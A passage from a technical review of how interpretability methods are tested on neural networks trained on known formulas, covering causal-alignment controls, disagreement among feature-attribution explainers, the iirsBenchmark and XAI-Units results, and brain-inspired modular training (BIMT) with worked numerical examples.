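For the inputs 0.6 and 0.2, the formula with three squares correctly gives 0.12. If only (x1 + x2)² changes from 0.64 to 1, it gives (1 − 0.36 − 0.04)/2 = 0.30, while the formula with two squares gives 0.21. A search that reaches high accuracy with either 0.21 or 0.30 as its target is too flexible to support the claim that the network uses either formula. The addition experiment failed a similar control. Sutter and colleagues (2026) report that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no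 correct account of carrying predicts.

A third control is to delete the directions that a search has found. If the network uses them, deleting them should damage its outputs more than deleting random directions does. A large drop in performance supports the claim that the network uses these directions, but a small drop doesn't rule it out, because the network may have a backup.

It also helps to check that the method can find A when the network does use it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes interchange intervention training, which trains a network to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would. A researcher could train one network this way on the distance formula and another in the ordinary way. If the method fails to find A in the first network, its failure on the second is very little evidence that the second doesn't use A. Success on the first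 is limited evidence that the method would find A in an ordinary network that uses it, because interchange intervention training may have made A unusually easy to find.

Finally, both network training and the alignment search need several seeds. The result across trained networks should be a count, such as finding A in the second layer of seven out of ten networks. The alignment search also starts from random values, so it can return a different map each time. Anyone who reports the best of ten searches on a trained network should also report the best of ten on the untrained one.

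### When several explanations pass

Careful controls remove many false explanations, but more than one explanation may remain. Méloux and colleagues found this in many XOR networks besides the one they searched exhaustively. They compared networks of different widths with every XOR formula of limited depth built from AND, OR and NOT. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match between a formula's steps and groups of neurons. The median number of matches rose from 8 in the narrowest networks to 3,700 in the widest. The same problem appeared beyond toy tasks, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

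Better training helped only to a limited degree. The researchers concluded that stopping training before the networks computed their logic gates perfectly was unlikely to account for all the explanations that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of ways to interpret them, and did not significantly change the number of matches found by starting from a formula.

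Fewer candidate explanations should pass the test when the formula is continuous, because its predictions are more specific. XOR has only two possible answers, so a wrong explanation will often predict the right one, whereas a continuous formula can give values such as 0.21 and 0.30, which are easy to tell apart. This is an argument by analogy, since these experiments tested logic gates and digit images. The argument also holds only if the alignment map is too simple to produce both numbers.

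An obvious way to choose among the surviving explanations is to prefer the simplest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make a version of this precise in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where the explanation and the network have the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where their internal steps also match. They propose taking the shortest explanation that meets a minimum level of faithfulness for each component, not just for the final output. Checking each component helps with formula tasks, because the target formula is often the shortest description of the outputs and would be chosen too easily if only outputs counted. Choosing the shortest explanation is harder to defend as a guide to what the network does, because training doesn't necessarily favour the steps that are shortest to write down, and Méloux and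 colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits. In a formula task, the researcher would list each way of computing the formula that they tried, the alignment maps they allowed, and the score of each combination. Suppose a network trained on x1·x2 gives 0.21, as the formula with two squares predicts, and no linear map brings it to the 0.30 that the rival formula predicts. The researcher can then reject the rival formula for linear maps at the layer tested, but an untested third way of computing the product might still fit.

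## Testing feature-importance scores against known equations

Feature-importance scores are easier to check than claims about a network's internal steps, because most feature attribution methods need only a function to evaluate, such as a known equation. Researchers can apply the same method (an *explainer*) to the target formula and to a model fitted to the formula's data, then compare the model's scores with the formula's scores, which are the reference explanation. The reference depends on the explainer as well as the formula, because explainers measure different things.

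### How five explainers score an input

The *partial effect* of input j is the slope of the output with respect to that input while the others stay fixed:

PEj = ∂f/∂xj.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here they divide the difference between the output at x and the output at a *baseline* b, an input chosen for comparison. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S keep their values and the others take their baseline values. With d inputs, the score of input j is

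φj = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. This amounts to moving the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes when j moves, and averaging over all possible orders. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate these values, usually by averaging over many baselines drawn from the data.

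*Integrated gradients* moves all the inputs together along a straight line from b to x. It averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the distance that the input has moved:

IGj = (xj − bj) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj (b + α(x − b)) dα.

LIME samples points around x, gives the closer ones more weight, fits a linear model to the outputs at those points, and uses its coefficients as scores. Permutation importance shuffles one input's column and measures how far the model's R² falls. It gives each input a single *global* score for the whole data set, while the other four methods give *local* scores for one point.

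### Correct scores that disagree

For example, f = x1·x2 equals 6 at the point (2, 3) and 1 at the baseline (1, 1). Its slope is x2 with respect to x1 and x1 with respect to x2, so the partial effects at (2, 3) are (3, 2).

The Shapley values average each variable's contribution over the two orders in which x1 and x2 can change. If x1 changes first, the output goes from 1 to 2 to 6, so x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 4. If x2 changes first, the output goes from 1 to 3 to 6, so x2 contributes 2 and x1 contributes 3. The averages are 2 for x1 and 3 for x2.

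Integrated gradients follows the line (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The slope for x1 is 1 + 2α, which averages 2, and x1 moves by 1, so its score is 2. The slope for x2 is 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and x2 moves by 2, so its score is 3.

| Explainer | x1 | x2 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial effects | 3 | 2 | Effect of a tiny change in the input |
| LIME, with symmetric samples | 3 | 2 | Slope of the best linear fit nearby |
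| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | Share of the rise from 1 to 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | Share of the same rise, along a straight line |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 2) | 5 | 1 | Share of the rise from 0 to 6 |

The ranking reverses even though every calculation is correct. A small change in x1 has more effect because the formula multiplies it by 3, but x2 accounts for more of the rise because it has moved further from the baseline. An equation therefore determines a reference score only once someone has chosen what the score should measure.

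That question includes both the baseline, as the last row of the table shows, and the method, because Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even with the same baseline. For x1·x2² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are ½ for each variable, while integrated gradients gives ⅓ for x1 and ⅔ for x2.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explainers to choices like these, and consider the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed. One choice they discuss is how to remove an input. An explainer can replace it with values drawn at random from the data, or only with values from data points that match the remaining inputs. Suppose f = x1 and x2 always equals x1. The Shapley value of x2 is zero with random draws, but x2 gets half the credit with matching draws because knowing x2 is enough to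 know x1. The two approaches agree when the inputs are independent, which a researcher can ensure in a formula task by sampling each input separately.

Some researchers use deletion tests to try to avoid needing a reference. They replace inputs with baseline values in the order the explainer ranks them, highest first, and prefer the explainer whose ranking makes the output fall fastest. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the results depend heavily on the baseline, and the product formula illustrates this. With baseline (1, 1), deleting x2 first lowers the output from 6 to 2, while deleting x1 first lowers it only to 3, so the test favours the Shapley ranking. With baseline (0, 2), deleting x1 first lowers the output to 0, while deleting x2 first lowers it only to 4, so the test favours the ranking by partial effects.

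### iirsBenchmark

Aldeia and de França avoid the problem by comparing each explainer only with itself. Their benchmark, iirsBenchmark, compares a fitted model's SHAP scores with the SHAP scores for the true equation, and does the same for every other explainer.

They used the 100 main Feynman equations, with 1,000 noise-free training points and 30 test points for each. They fitted ten kinds of model:

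- two symbolic regression programs, Operon and ITEA
- an MLP with one or two hidden layers
- a support vector machine
- k-nearest neighbours, which averages the outputs of similar training points
- a single decision tree, and two methods that combine many trees (random forest and XGB)
- linear regression, and LASSO, a version that penalises large coefficients.

They tuned all of these except plain linear regression, and ran the ones that involve chance 30 times per equation.

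The benchmark has eight explainers, plus a control that assigns random scores. Five are described above, and the other three are ELA, SAGE and Morris sensitivity. ELA is a variant of LIME that uses nearby data points instead of new samples. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to a model's predictive power, and Morris sensitivity averages the effects of small steps in one input at a time.

Three measures test the robustness of local explanations, using points very close to the original:

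- *Stability* is the average squared distance between the explanation of a point and the explanations of its neighbours. Lower is better.
- *Infidelity* uses the scores to predict how the output will change when the inputs change, and averages the squared error of that prediction. Lower is better.
- *Jaccard stability* compares the sets of top-ranked inputs at neighbouring points. Aldeia and de França looked only at the top input, so it measures how often that input stays the same.

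Infidelity favours partial effects by design when the changes to the inputs are small. In the product example, lowering x1 from 2 to 1.9 lowers the output by 0.3. Multiplying the change in x1 by the partial effect gives exactly that (0.1 × 3), while multiplying it by the Shapley value gives 0.2.

Two further measures compare a model's explanation with the reference. *Cosine similarity* is 1 if the two lists of scores point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The *normalised mean squared error* (NMSE) divides the squared difference between the lists by the spread of the reference scores, so it also reflects errors in the size of the scores. If the reference is (3, 2) and the explanation is (2, 3), the cosine similarity is 12/13, or 0.92, although the ranking is backwards. The NMSE is 2/0.5 = 4, which is worse than the NMSE of 1 from giving both inputs the average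 score of 2.5.

The benchmark's results have the same weakness. For global explanations, random scores had a median cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the model. Most global scores are positive, so even random ones point in roughly similar directions. SHAP scored 0.99 or 1.00 with every kind of model, including linear regression, which fitted the equations poorly. NMSE separated the models much better, with far larger errors for linear regression and LASSO than for the symbolic regression programs.

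Operon and ITEA made the most accurate predictions, and between them recovered the exact formula for about 42% of the equations. Local explanations of their models were closest to the reference for every explainer except LIME, which did about equally well on all models. For the harder-to-read models, such as the MLP and the random forest, SHAP had the smallest errors.

In their abstract, Aldeia and de França call partial effects and SHAP the most robust explainers. The evidence for partial effects comes from only four kinds of model (linear regression, LASSO, Operon and ITEA), all of which return formulas that a program can differentiate. The benchmark has no partial-effects results for the MLP, so it can't show how robust partial effects are on neural networks.

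The abstract also says that integrated gradients was unstable only with tree-based models, but the detailed results show that it was unstable with k-nearest neighbours too. With both kinds of model, it did worse than random scores on the stability measure. Their outputs stay flat and then jump, so a slope computed from nearby points is either zero or very large. The instability therefore comes from a poor match between explainer and model and has little to do with the equations.

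Running time also varied widely. For the MLP, the median time for a global explanation was 0.4 seconds with Morris sensitivity, 40 seconds with SHAP and over nine minutes with SAGE.

### Four harder formulas

Aldeia and de França also tested four formulas that are known to be difficult for symbolic regression:

| Name | Formula | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Korns-11 | 6.87 + 11·cos(7.23x³) | 5, of which 4 are irrelevant |
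| Korns-12 | 2 − 2.1·cos(9.8x)·sin(1.3w) | 5, of which 3 are irrelevant |
| Vladislavleva-4 | 10 / (5 + Σ(xi − 3)²) | 5 |
| Pagie-1 | 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴) | 2 |

Only Pagie-1 yielded accurate models. Korns-11 was close to impossible to learn from the data provided. The 1,000 training values of x lie between −50 and 10, about 0.06 apart on average. Near x = 10, the cosine in its equation completes a full cycle every 0.003, so it goes through about 20 cycles between neighbouring points.

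The explanations were also poor. For Korns-11, only x should get a non-zero partial effect. One typical ITEA model was a sum of nine cosines that used all five inputs, and at some points its partial effect was zero for x and large for other inputs. The median cosine similarity of ITEA's partial effects was −0.07. Partial effects are exact derivatives of the model's formula, so these errors came from the model rather than the explainer.

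On Korns-12, integrated gradients had a cosine similarity of 1.00 with ITEA but an NMSE of about 13 million. The scores pointed in the right direction but were far off in size, so cosine similarity alone would have made the explanation look perfect.

The Pagie-1 result is harder to interpret. ITEA's prediction error rounded to zero, yet its SHAP scores had a cosine similarity of −0.61. Aldeia and de França conclude that a model can predict test data perfectly and still behave differently from the true equation. But the same models' partial effects had a cosine similarity of 1.00, so part of the mismatch may come from the SHAP estimates.

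### Separating the explainer's errors from the model's

Comparing an explainer's scores for a fitted model with its scores for the true equation measures how much the explanation changes when the model replaces the equation, but not whether the explanation of the equation was right. An explainer that returned the scores (1, 2) for every function of two inputs would match its reference exactly and be perfectly stable. Infidelity is the only one of the five measures in iirsBenchmark that would detect this failure.

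Finding the source of an error requires two more comparisons, both of which need a way to calculate the intended score exactly. The first compares the explainer's scores for the equation with the exact scores, to find errors in the explainer. The second compares exact scores for the fitted model with those for the equation, to find the effect of the model's errors. These calculations take little compute for partial effects and small numbers of inputs.

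Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, bring a similar separation to neural networks. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network computes a known function, and then train ordinary networks on data from the same function. An explainer that fails on the handcrafted network can't blame inaccurate predictions. The table gives the mean squared error of three explainers on two of their tasks:

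| Explainer | Weighted sum, handcrafted | Weighted sum, trained | Interaction, handcrafted | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP are two ways to estimate Shapley values. In the interaction task, a switch c, which is 0 or 1, determines the weight on another input x. The two methods' errors on this task come partly from the reference scores, so they aren't clear evidence that the methods mishandle interactions. Lee and colleagues calculate the reference scores by setting x to zero first and c second. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1, and the input is x = 2 with c = 1. The output is 6. Setting x to zero removes all of it, so x gets 6 and c gets 0. The exact Shapley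 values are 4 for x and 2 for c, because they average over both orders. Even an exact Shapley calculation would therefore differ from the reference and be counted as wrong. KernelSHAP's larger error is probably due to less accurate estimates, since both methods estimate the same values.

Integrated gradients evaluates the trained networks at values of c between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data. A network whose weight rose smoothly from 1 to 3 over that interval would predict every data point perfectly, but integrated gradients would give 4 and 2 instead of 6 and 0. Part of the increase from 0.000 to 0.084 could come from the networks' behaviour in this interval, which the data don't constrain, rather than from poor predictions.

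Handcrafted networks can also be harder to explain than trained ones. In a task where some inputs cancel the effect of others, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handcrafted networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. The handcrafted design cancels an input by making slopes inside the network zero, which hides both that input and the one that cancels it from explainers that rely on slopes. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons.

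The handcrafted networks were particularly useful for finding a software fault. DeepLIFT, an explainer that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, had an error of 62.9 on a handcrafted classifier. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum, a widely used library, applied in the wrong place. When they corrected the step, the error fell to zero. The faulty version had an error of only 0.002 on the trained networks, so they would probably have missed the fault without the handcrafted network.

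### Reference scores in other recent tests

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained an MLP to decide whether

0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2)

is above 0.6. Each input takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. To get an input's reference score, they lower it by one step and measure the change in the network's output, so an explainer isn't penalised for the network's mistakes.

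They scored explainers by their similarity to this reference, where 1 is a perfect match. The gradient, which is the same as partial effects, scored 0.980. Integrated gradients scored 0.642, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560. The reference, a one-step change divided by the size of the step, is almost the definition of a slope, so the gradient's high score isn't good evidence that it is the best explainer. The other three methods measured something different because they compared the input with zero.

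Those questions have different exact answers for the sum itself, before the network classifies it as above 0.6 or not. At (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), the first sine has almost levelled off, so x1 accounts for only 18% of the total slope, while x2 accounts for 55% and x3 for 27%. Relative to zero, however, x1 contributes 81% of the sum, x2 13% and x3 6%. The similarity between the two answers is only 0.37.

*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses a sine task of the same name with a fourth input that has no effect, and sets the reference scores to 4, 2, 1 and 0 at every point. These scores reflect the order of the inputs' overall importance, but they are a poor standard for local explanations because the slope of a sine changes from point to point. At the point above, an explainer that correctly reported the slopes would rank x1 third and receive a lower score as a result.

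In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) calculates the reference scores from the formula instead of the network. In his interaction task, the correct class is the one with the highest of three scores, plus some noise: x0·x1 + x2, x3·x4 + x5, and x0·x3 + x1·x4. Another 14 inputs are irrelevant. The reference score for an input is its value multiplied by the slope of the true score with respect to that input, expressed as a share of the total. He compares four standard explainers with his own method, which filters the network's gradients to suppress directions that matter little across the training data.

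| Explainer | Rank correlation with the reference | Share given to irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.431 | 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.230 | 0.629 |

Giving all 20 inputs the same score would put 0.70 of the total score on the irrelevant ones, so every explainer looks weak. The rank correlation is part of the reason, because the reference ties all the irrelevant inputs at zero, and an explainer that gives them even slightly different scores can reach a correlation of at most 0.81.

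The networks are probably a larger part of the reason. Input × gradient calculates exactly the same quantity as the reference, but for the network instead of the formula, so its poor result comes mainly from differences between the two. A classifier only has to learn which score is highest. Adding the same function of the inputs to all three scores would change the slopes, and therefore the explanations, without changing any predictions.

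The networks also classified all of their training data correctly, despite the noise in the labels, and about 84% of the test data. They may well have used the irrelevant inputs to fit the noisy labels. Katakam recognises this possibility for test points that the network gets wrong, and he leaves those out, but the network may also use irrelevant inputs when its predictions are correct. If it does, his filter scores better partly because it hides that use. Varying the irrelevant inputs one at a time would show whether the networks use them.

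## Testing a training method meant to make network structure visible

Researchers can apply probes, interventions and importance scores to any trained network. They can also change the training so that the finished network is easier to read. Liu and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), in 2023 and tried it first on formulas. Those experiments produced the distance network with a single active neuron in one layer.

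The idea comes from how brains are wired. Long nerve fibres use energy and take up space, so neurons that communicate tend to sit close together and form modules, which are groups with dense connections inside and few connections to the outside. Ordinary training doesn't favour such an arrangement, because reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights changes neither the network's predictions nor the usual penalties on large weights.

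### Charging for long connections

BIMT gives every neuron a position on a plane. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons across a width A, and neighbouring rows are a distance y* apart. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus y*. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ · (Σ d·|w| + Σ y*·|b|),

where the first sum runs over all weights w and the second over all biases b. A connection is cheap if it is short or weak, and λ sets how much the total cost counts against accuracy. If A is 0, all connections have the same length, and the penalty becomes ordinary *L1 regularisation*, which pushes many weights towards zero wherever they are.

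Every 200 training steps, the program also tries to rearrange the neurons:

1. It scores each neuron by adding up the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. It selects the neurons with the highest scores in each layer, six per layer in the formula tests.
3. For each of these, it finds the neuron in the same layer whose place would reduce the total cost most, and swaps the two if the cost goes down.

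Suppose two inputs sit at positions 0 and 1, each with a hidden neuron directly below it, and the distance between layers is y* = 0.1. The left input connects to the right neuron with weight 2, and the right input connects to the left neuron with weight 3. Each connection has length 1.1, so the total penalty, weight times length, is 2.2 + 3.3 = 5.5. Swapping the two neurons shortens each connection to 0.1 and reduces the penalty to 0.5, assuming the penalty on outgoing connections stays the same. The network still computes the same function because the neurons keep their weights. Gradual training could reach this arrangement only by shrinking the old weights while growing new ones, and it can get stuck because predictions may get worse along the way.

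For the formula tests, Liu and colleagues drew each input uniformly from −1 to 1 and trained for 20,000 steps with A = 2 and y* = 0.1. They set λ to 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000, and 0.001 again for the last 5,000.

### Three formulas

They chose three formulas, each with a structure that they hoped to see in a drawing of the finished network:

| Structure | Target formula | What the drawing showed |
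|---|---|---|
| Independence | y1 = x2² + sin(πx4), y2 = (x1 + x3)³ | Two separate modules, one for x2 and x4, the other for x1 and x3 |
| Feature sharing | y1 = x1², y2 = x1² + x2², y3 = x1² + x2² + x3² | Three active neurons in one layer, one for each square |
| Compositionality | y = sqrt((x1 − x2)² + (x3 − x4)²) | One active neuron in one layer, which tracked the sum under the root |

All three drawings matched the researchers' expectations. The price was a less accurate network. These are the test losses from the original preprint:

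| Structure | Without BIMT | With BIMT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 |
| Feature sharing | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 |
| Compositionality | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 10.8 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as "no or modest performance drop", a phrase that also covers classification tasks on which accuracy stayed at 100%. That description is hard to reconcile with eightfold and elevenfold rises in loss, although both losses started very small. For the distance formula, the typical error (the square root of the loss) rose from about 0.011 to 0.036, while the average distance on these inputs is 1.04. Someone who only wanted predictions might well consider that increase modest.

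The drop looks larger against the standard that Matsubara and colleagues use for an accurate model, an R² above 0.999. Calculating R² from the loss and the variance of the true distances gives about 0.9995 for the ordinary network and 0.995 for the BIMT network, so only the ordinary network meets the standard. Both networks meet it on feature sharing, but neither does on independence, so the small ratio there partly reflects the ordinary network's poor fit.

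### Comparison with plain L1 regularisation

BIMT includes an L1 penalty, so the drawings alone don't show how much its two new ingredients, distance and swapping, contribute. In the published version of the paper, Liu and colleagues averaged results over five seeds and added networks trained with plain L1 regularisation for comparison. They also calculated the networks' *modularity* using Newman's method, which divides the neurons into groups and compares the share of connection strength inside the groups with the share expected from random wiring. A higher value means the groups are more separate.

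| | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, independence | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Loss, feature sharing | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Loss, compositionality | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Modularity, independence | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Modularity, feature sharing | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Modularity, compositionality | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |

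BIMT has the highest modularity on every formula, but plain L1 achieves between 74% and 82% of the gain, and its loss on the last two formulas is about a seventh of BIMT's. Most of the extra error on these tasks therefore comes with a fairly small increase in modularity.

The two penalties may also have differed in strength. If the L1 networks had the same settings apart from A = 0, each of their connections had a length of 0.1. With A = 2, two neurons at random positions are about 0.67 apart horizontally, so a typical connection has a length of 0.77 and is penalized nearly eight times as heavily. A stronger L1 penalty might have narrowed the gap in modularity, but would probably also have increased the loss.

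BIMT did better in another experiment. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the pair of outputs x1·x4 + x2·x3 and x1·x4 − x2·x3, using no penalty, L1 alone, L1 with distance, L1 with swaps, and full BIMT. The BIMT network had two clear parallel modules and a lower loss than the network with L1 alone. They then removed the smallest weights and biases step by step and tracked the loss. Full BIMT and L1 with distance did best, so swapping did little to make networks easier to prune. The main benefit of swapping seems to be a tidier drawing of the network, which is useful because BIMT relies on people inspecting these drawings.

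### How a BIMT network squares a number

Because so few connections remain, Liu and colleagues could write out what parts of the networks compute. In the independence network, they found this replacement for a square:

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

Each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called SiLU. At x = 0.5, the argument of σ is 0.765 and its value is about 0.522, so the approximation gives −0.665 + 0.961, or about 0.30. The true square is 0.25.

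It works because σ(z) is close to z/2 + z²/4 when z is small. The second term in the formula is then about 1.41x + 1.08x², and the first term cancels all but about 0.08x of the 1.41x. Because of this remainder, the network gives slightly different outputs for 1 and −1, although their squares are equal.

In the feature-sharing network, the researchers found a different replacement for the same square:

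x² ≈ 0.35σ[1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)].

| x | True square | Independence network | Feature-sharing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Both approximations are reasonable between −1 and 1, where the networks were trained, and both fail at 2. For large positive x, σ(1.53x) is almost equal to 1.53x, so the first approximation becomes a straight line with a slope of about 1.5. At x = 10 it gives roughly 15 instead of 100. The description "this part of the network computes x²" is therefore right only within the training range, and the two networks approximate x² by different steps. The weights reveal this, but the formula and the drawing of the modules do not.

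### What a sparse drawing proves

Missing connections are the most informative part of a BIMT drawing. If the independence network has no path from x2 to y2, changing x2 cannot change y2, even for inputs outside the training range. The presence of a path does not guarantee that x2 affects y2, because the effects of two paths can cancel.

The distance network has a single active neuron. If all the information about the input passes through it, two inputs that give it the same activation must produce the same output, so in an accurate network its activation must determine the distance. But the sum under the square root and the root itself both determine the distance, since each can be calculated from the other, and we can't tell from the wiring alone which one the neuron holds.

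The neuron's strong correlation with the sum doesn't show that it encodes the sum rather than the root, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97 on these inputs. An interchange intervention wouldn't distinguish them either, because it would produce the other input's distance whether the neuron encodes the sum or the root.

The relation between the neuron's activation and the network's output does distinguish them. For example, three inputs with distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have sums of 0.25, 1 and 2.25. If the neuron holds the root, its activation changes by equal steps across these inputs. If it holds the sum, the second step is 1.67 times the first. Liu and colleagues plotted the neuron's activation against the network's output, and the curve closely follows a square root. This is good evidence that the neuron holds a shifted and rescaled version of the sum, and that the later layers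 take the root.

For feature sharing, too, the evidence comes from examining what the neurons compute. The count would also have been three if the neurons had held the running totals (x1², x1² + x2² and so on) instead of the separate squares, because subtraction turns one set into the other. The recovered approximation takes a single input x, which fits separate squares.

### Judging by eye

These arguments work only if the connections too faint to see don't matter. Liu and colleagues drew every weight as a line, with a thickness proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest in its layer. They explain that the drawings look sparse because people can't see very thin lines. A hundred connections at 1% of the largest weight would be almost invisible, yet together they could have as much influence as the thickest line. Setting the faint weights to zero and measuring the loss again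 would show whether a neuron that looks alone in its layer really is.

Another difficulty is that the drawings can be quite sensitive to the random seed, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, though they say the global structure is usually similar. On modular addition, random changes to the starting weights with a standard deviation of one millionth were enough to alter the final layers. For the formulas, the averages over five seeds cover loss and modularity, but not how often an observer who doesn't know the formula could pick out the modules.

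The choice of formulas also favours the method. Each has at most four inputs, and the researchers selected each one because it has the kind of structure BIMT is meant to reveal. Because BIMT rewards separation, it could plausibly produce convincing modules even for a formula without separable parts. A test on such a formula would show whether it does. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already used a suitable baseline. It divided networks into clusters with an algorithm and compared trained networks with random ones that had the same distribution of weights. The trained networks were often, but not always, easier to divide.

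This matters little when BIMT is used to study an unknown formula. Liu and colleagues present it as a supplement to symbolic regression, for when a search for the complete formula fails but knowing its broad structure would still be useful. For that purpose, the network only has to reflect the data. Explaining an existing network is harder, because BIMT produces a new network that may work differently.

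### Later tests on known functions

*KAN 2.0* (2024) reused the neuron swaps on a task that takes nine inputs, each 0 or 1, finds the majority value in each group of three, and then takes the majority of the three results. In an MLP, the first layer's weights gave some indication of the groups, but the overall structure was unclear with or without the swaps. The structure was clear in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight.

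The same paper offers tests that don't depend on a drawing. Two inputs contribute separately to a sum if the slope with respect to one doesn't change when the other moves, as in x2² + sin(πx4). Two inputs x1 and x2 affect the output only through some combined quantity if the ratio of their slopes stays the same when the remaining inputs change. In the distance formula, the two slopes are always equal and opposite, whatever x3 and x4 are, so the pair passes this test. A program can repeat such tests on larger groups of inputs to build a tree of the function's parts.

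Both KANs and MLPs led to the correct tree for (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)² and sin(x1)/√(x2² + x3²) once they had trained long enough. Earlier in training, the networks for the second formula appeared to treat all three inputs as separate factors. The results can depend on the seed and the chosen thresholds, and the tests need second derivatives, which training doesn't control directly. For example, adding 0.01·sin(100x) to a network's output changes no prediction by more than 0.01 but changes the second derivative by up to 100. Like other checks on outputs, these tests can't show whether a neuron holds the sum or the root.

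Markidis (2024), in *Brain-Inspired Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, applied BIMT to differential equations with known solutions. Here the training penalises a network for violating the equation, so it never sees the solution itself. In his main example, the second derivative of the solution must equal

sin(t) + 4·sin(2t) + 9·sin(3t) + 16·sin(4t),

and the solution must be zero at t = 0 and t = 2π. The answer is −(sin(t) + sin(2t) + sin(3t) + sin(4t)). BIMT reduced the network to a small part of its original connections, and its error was 0.023, compared with 0.0094 for a fully connected network.

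Markidis's simpler equations show that a short formula does not always produce a sparse network. With sin(t) alone on the right-hand side, the solution is −sin(t), and BIMT left three hidden neurons. With 16·sin(4t), the solution is −sin(4t), which is just as short, but the network stayed fully connected. The logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve, needed only one hidden neuron, perhaps because the neurons' nonlinear function is partly built from the same curve. He notes that other nonlinear functions lead to slightly different networks. The size of the trained network therefore depends on how easily its neurons can reproduce the formula over the training range.

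Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT makes other interpretability methods work better. He used activation patching to look for neurons that detect circles in networks that classify handwritten digits, and he reports that BIMT gave better and sparser circuits in less time than the alternatives, including plain L1. It would be useful to repeat the comparison on formulas, because nobody knows independently whether the digit networks detect circles at all.

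A related project found several mechanisms for a single formula. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, trained one network to generate the weights of another, with a setting that trades accuracy for simplicity. The generated network had to add up the absolute values of 16 inputs. Over 33 seeds, the researchers found three methods, only one of which they had expected. Two of them are easy to write down with ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise:

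- |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per input.
- |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x), which takes one neuron per input plus one that adds up all the inputs.

For x = −3, the first method gives 0 + 3 and the second gives −3 + 6. The second was the most common and needs 17 neurons instead of 32. It also resembles how the BIMT network approximated a square by combining a straight line with a bent one. The third method gets a rough answer by adding up many neurons with random weights.

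Liao and colleagues first noticed the three methods in drawings of the networks. They then defined numerical measures that sort the networks automatically, although they chose the boundaries between groups by hand. They also trained a network on the same task in the ordinary way. It was more accurate than the generated networks, but its drawing was tangled, and they could offer only a hypothesis about how it worked.

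## Testing tools that extract a formula from a trained network

BIMT removes so many connections that Liu, Gan and Tegmark could write out parts of their networks as short expressions. Most networks are too dense for this. *Symbolic distillation* searches for a formula instead, treating one component of the network as an unknown function:

1. Run the network on sample data and record the values that enter and leave the component.
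2. Use symbolic regression to search for expressions that turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.
3. Keep the most accurate expression of each length, and choose the one with the best balance between error and length.
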